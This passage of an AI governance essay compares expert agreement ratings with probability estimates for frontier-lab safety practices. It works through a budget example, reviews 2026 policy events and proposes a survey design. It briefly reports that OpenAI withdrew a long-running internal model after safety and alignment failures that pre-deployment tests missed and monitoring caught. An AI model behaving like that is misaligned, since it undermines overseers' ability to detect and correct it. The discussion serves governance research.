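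Ratings also suggest false precision, as the nearly equal averages at the top of the 2023 survey showed. The remedy for both ratings and probabilities is to publish the spread. For a probability, this means each expert's own range as well as the variation between experts. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic, for example, was 0.15% to 13%, which makes the uncertainty clear.

A summary rating can hide disagreement, which is a further argument for numbers. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) examined how the make-up of a nine-member panel on aneurysm surgery related to its final ratings. Vascular surgeons, who perform these operations, rated them as more necessary than the other panel members did, with averages of 6.8 and 5.8 across 221 types of case. A single figure for the whole panel hides this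 difference, and adding one more surgeon would have changed that figure.

But the researchers found this disagreement in the ratings by separating them by specialty. In the 1998 aneurysm study, asking for probabilities didn't reveal noticeably more disagreement either. After the researchers sorted the estimates into three categories, the panellists agreed about as little as they had in their overall ratings. The reported kappa was 0.07, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.72, so the comparison can't rule out a real difference between the methods.

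Sorting probabilities into categories or reporting only the median loses much of their extra information. From the original estimates, two experts who both call an audit effective can discover that one expects it to halve the risk and the other expects it to reduce the risk by 1%. They can then ask whether they disagree about what auditors would find or about what companies would do next. Ranks don't show how large a reduction each expert expects, and they may also depend on the question asked, as the rank of overreliance on AI did in the study by Saeri and colleagues.

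## Which decisions each kind of answer can inform

Some decisions depend on how much a practice reduces risk, and others only on whether people will accept it. Schuett and colleagues proposed three uses for their 2023 results: AI labs could look for gaps in their practices, standards bodies could decide what to include in standards, and regulators could prioritize policies. The agreement ratings are a good basis for finding gaps and drafting standards, but a poor one for setting a regulator's priorities.

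### Gaps, standards and priorities

In a gap analysis, a lab compares what it does with a list of what a responsible lab would do. Expert endorsements are a reasonable source for that list. If 98% of experts, many of them at labs, think labs should commission model audits, a lab that commissions none should at least be able to explain why. It can look for that explanation without knowing how much audits reduce risk.

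The 2023 statements are worded abstractly, which makes the list easy to satisfy. A lab that gave outsiders two weeks of access to the customer version of its model could claim to have commissioned a third-party audit. It would probably not meet the description that Uuk and colleagues gave their respondents, in which auditors can fine-tune the model (train it further, to see what it might do if others used or modified it) or get other suitable technical access. A lab should check itself against the more detailed description where one exists.

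A lab can't decide where to begin from a list of gaps alone, either. If it lacks twelve of the fifty practices and can introduce only three this year, it needs some idea of what each missing practice would achieve and cost.

Schuett and colleagues also hoped that standards bodies would build on the practices with broad support. A drafting committee that needs wide consent can save time by starting with practices that few experts oppose.

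Some of the paper's recommendations go further than its results. It suggests that European standards on risk management should include a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit team and an enterprise risk management framework. The first three had mean agreement scores of 1.3 or 1.4. But many respondents were unfamiliar with enterprise risk management, so a standards committee would have to explain it before counting on their support.

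When a legislature makes a standard compulsory, companies that never agreed to it have to pay for it, so the legislature should know what the public gets in return. The paper says that American regulators and legislators can use its findings to prioritise policies. To do that, they would need to know how much each policy would reduce risk and what it would cost, and the survey asked about neither. The paper also suggests, more modestly, that people drafting regulations could use the findings to decide which provisions to include. High ratings are a fair reason to consider a provision, but not to fund it ahead of another.

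Effectiveness ratings are a little more useful to a regulator. Uuk and colleagues named eight priority measures, which experts had often shortlisted and also tended to rate as effective against all four risks. The eight include audits, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers (66% to 75% agreement, depending on the risk) and outside checks on how companies test for dangerous capabilities (63% to 83%). A regulator who has already decided to work on one of the four risks could use the ratings for that risk to choose which measures to study first. To choose which to fund, the regulator would also need their costs and some estimate of how much each measure would reduce the risk.

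### Spending a budget of 5

Suppose that a regulator has a budget of 5 units and can choose among three practices. All the numbers are invented.

| Practice | Cost | Reduction in risk (pp) | Reduction per unit of cost | Expert support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 98% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 90% |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 60% |

A regulator who starts with the most popular practice will choose A and then B, which uses up the budget. If their effects add, A and B together reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points. Spending the same money on C would reduce it by 4 percentage points.

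This comparison can be useful even if the estimate for C is inaccurate. If the experts had overestimated C's effect threefold, the true reduction would be 1.33 points, which is still more than 1.2. The regulator only has to judge whether C's effect is above or below 1.2 points. People who object to the false precision of such estimates are right that nobody can tell 4 points from 3.5, but this decision doesn't require that distinction.

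So far the example assumes that the regulator can simply impose any of the practices. Suppose instead that each needs a new law, and that C has a 25% chance of passing while A and B each have a 90% chance. The expected reductions are then

C: 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 pp

A and B: 0.90 × 1.2 = 1.08 pp

A and B are now slightly better. C would need a 27% chance of passing to match them, and few people can tell a 27% chance from a 25% one. The result also depends on A and B catching different problems. If they catch some of the same ones and together reduce the risk by only 1.1 points, their expected reduction is 0.99 points and C is narrowly ahead again.

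Expert support matters because it affects whether anyone adopts a practice, but it isn't the same as the chance of adoption, since legislators also listen to voters, companies and their own party. In the example, C therefore has 60% support among experts but only a 25% chance of becoming law. If C's 4 points are the average of all the experts' estimates, they already include the doubters' low ones, so the regulator would count those doubts twice by multiplying the 4 points by 60%.

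The regulator may also be able to try A and B if C fails. If a failed attempt to pass C has almost no downside and leaves A and B as likely to pass as before, the best plan is to attempt C first. The expected reduction is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1.08, or 1.81 points, well above either option alone. A campaign group that spends its whole budget promoting C can't turn to A and B if C fails. A lab deciding on its own practices hardly has to consider the chance of adoption, because it can adopt C itself.

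### The ratings and later events

Since the 2023 ratings, legislators and AI companies have acted on several of the fifty practices, so readers may want to check the ratings against what happened.

Audits seem to be the clearest success. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Dougherty, 2026). According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), these audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, has the auditor report on compliance and on the developer's internal controls, starting in 2028, but doesn't require the auditor to test each model before its release. This is closer to the survey's third-party governance audits, which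 had less support, than to the audits that 98% of respondents endorsed.

The new law isn't evidence that audits reduce risk either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar point about a later proposal for compulsory testing and auditing. He writes that the major labs already test their models before release, but that this doesn't mean the tests, or audits, would have any "teeth".

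The statement that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities had a mean score of 1.6. Anthropic had a similar pledge, to pause if a model was about to reach a new capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also explained that some models had clearly come close to a capability level, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. The survey statement avoids this problem because it applies only when a lab has already detected the danger.

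Participants at the workshop held during the 2023 survey listed competition as one obstacle, describing it as the thought that "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will". An expert could believe this and still strongly agree that labs in general should pause.

Did dropping the pledge increase the risk? Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They were less worried than some other critics, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. An "escape clause" in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. They give no numbers, but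 the main part of the argument has this form:

increase in risk = fall in the chance of a pause × reduction in risk from a pause

Suppose that dropping the pledge cut Anthropic's chance of pausing from 15% to 5%, and that a pause would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. Dropping the pledge then increased the risk by 0.1 percentage points. But if a less careful rival would take the lead during a pause, as Anthropic fears, the pause might increase the risk, in which case dropping the pledge reduced it. A mean score of 1.6 for pausing doesn't help determine whether a pause would reduce or increase the risk.

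Under the same update, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it decided to go ahead. Survey respondents had ranked a very similar practice 22nd of fifty. But the update made security strong enough to stop state-level hackers from stealing a model a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a commitment by Anthropic, although most respondents had endorsed such security as an eventual goal. Anthropic points to a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection "currently not possible". The respondents may still be right about what labs should aim for, but their endorsement is little evidence of when a lab could achieve it.

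The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July. In November, the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the delay was not a response to any incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted it to go more slowly. Anyone comparing the 2023 rating with Anthropic's conduct might therefore have reached different conclusions in March and December.

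Treating internal deployments like external ones, by contrast, received a low rating but later looked important. It ranked 45th, with a mean of 1.0. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped using a long-running model inside the company after safety and alignment failures, and had since restored limited access (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). This incident doesn't necessarily show that the experts ranked the practice too low.

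A mean of 1.0 is still "somewhat agree", and the survey ranked practices by agreement, not by risk. The incident also fits better with close monitoring of deployed systems, which had almost unanimous support in the survey. The survey statement was specifically about risk assessment before internal deployment, but OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed the behaviour, and the company found it only by monitoring the model in use.

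The technology had also changed. Anthropic describes the large language models of September 2023 as essentially chat interfaces, whereas current ones can run code, use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. An expert who saw little danger in a lab's own use of its models in 2023 may have been right at the time. Internal use now gets much more attention. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists it among the risks the Illinois bill requires developers to address, and Amodei's proposals would require risk assessments before internal deployment. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If researchers repeated the survey today, this practice would probably rank higher.

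None of these cases measures how much a practice reduces risk, because nobody can observe the same company over the same months without the practice. Counting incidents doesn't solve this problem, because better safety work can produce a worse record. OpenAI found its model's failures by looking for them, and a company that didn't look would have had nothing to report. It is also easy to find examples for almost any conclusion among fifty practices and several large labs.

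A fairer test would follow all fifty practices at every major lab from 2023 onwards and see whether the highly rated ones spread faster. Researchers would need to define each practice before checking who had adopted it. Otherwise, a two-week test and a six-month audit could count as the same practice. The results would help with calculations like the one for practices A, B and C by showing how well endorsement predicts adoption, but they wouldn't show what the practices achieve once labs adopt them.

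### One questionnaire for both kinds of answer

A single questionnaire could collect most of what the budget example needs, if the same experts answered every question about the same precisely worded practice. The Illinois bill offers useful wording for a start. Under the engrossed text, an auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. Combining this with the model access that Uuk and colleagues describe gives a practice such as this:

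> From 1 January 2028, US law requires every AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit of each new frontier model before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company. The auditor has no financial interest in the developer, works for at least six weeks and can fine-tune the model. The developer must publish a summary of the findings but may release the model whatever the auditor finds.

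The questionnaire would also define "frontier model", for which the bill uses a limit on training compute, and the harm. Again the bill has a usable definition. The harm could be a single incident before the end of 2032 in which a frontier model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Each expert would then answer five questions:

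1. How far do you agree that the United States should adopt this law?
2. What would it cost developers each year, in money and in weeks of delay?
3. How probable is the harm if the law is not in force?
4. How probable is it if the law is in force, counting only what the law itself would cause?
5. What are your main reasons for each answer?

Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume good implementation. A legislature needs to know what the law would do in practice, so this questionnaire should instead describe the regulator's actual staff and powers. Experts who expect weak enforcement can then estimate a smaller risk reduction and say why.

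To compare the law's benefits with its costs, the experts should also give both probabilities for a harm much larger than $1 billion, such as the $100 billion loss that Saeri and colleagues used as an example of a catastrophe. If audits cost the industry $50 million a year, the total over the five years is $250 million. Leaving deaths aside, a fall of 1 percentage point in the probability of a $1 billion loss prevents $10 million of expected damage, far less than the audits cost. If a typical incident would cause $100 billion in damage, the same fall prevents $1 billion of expected damage, four times the cost of the audits.

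The order of the questions could influence the answers. An expert who has just strongly agreed with the law may feel obliged to report a large reduction, and one who has just written down 6% and 5.9% may become less enthusiastic about the law. Half the experts, chosen at random, should therefore give their endorsement first, and the other half their probabilities. Within each half, the computer can also randomise the order of the two probabilities.

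With 60 experts, randomising the order won't reveal small order effects. If endorsements have a standard deviation of 1 point on the scale from −2 to 2, the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.26, so the survey would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more. Randomising is still worthwhile because it stops the order from pushing everyone's answers in the same direction.

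Experts can't answer in this much detail about fifty practices. If each of the 60 experts answered about four of twelve practices, every practice would get 20 sets of answers. A small pilot should come first. Uuk and colleagues had 15 workshop attendees rate an early list of 37 measures, then refined it to 27. A pilot for this survey could ask people to describe the audit they had pictured, and the researchers could rewrite the survey text if the descriptions differed too much.

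The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting any answers. Schuett and colleagues did this in 2023 and reported where they had departed from the plan. Publishing a plan would matter even more for this questionnaire, because the same pairs of probabilities can yield several headline figures, and researchers who choose among them afterwards may favour the most striking. For decisions about spending, they could specify the mean of the individual reductions as the main result. They should also specify how they will treat contradictory answers, "I don't know" and baselines of zero.

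The plan should test how closely each expert's endorsements follow her own estimates of risk reduction across the four practices she rates. Comparing her answers only with one another removes the problem that some people tick "strongly agree" more readily than others. Her cost estimates would help show whether she is lukewarm about a practice because she thinks it does little or because she thinks it is too expensive. If endorsements closely follow expected risk reductions among practices of similar cost, later surveys could use quick ratings to choose which practices to ask the slower questions about. If they don't, researchers should look first at the experts' written reasons for an explanation.
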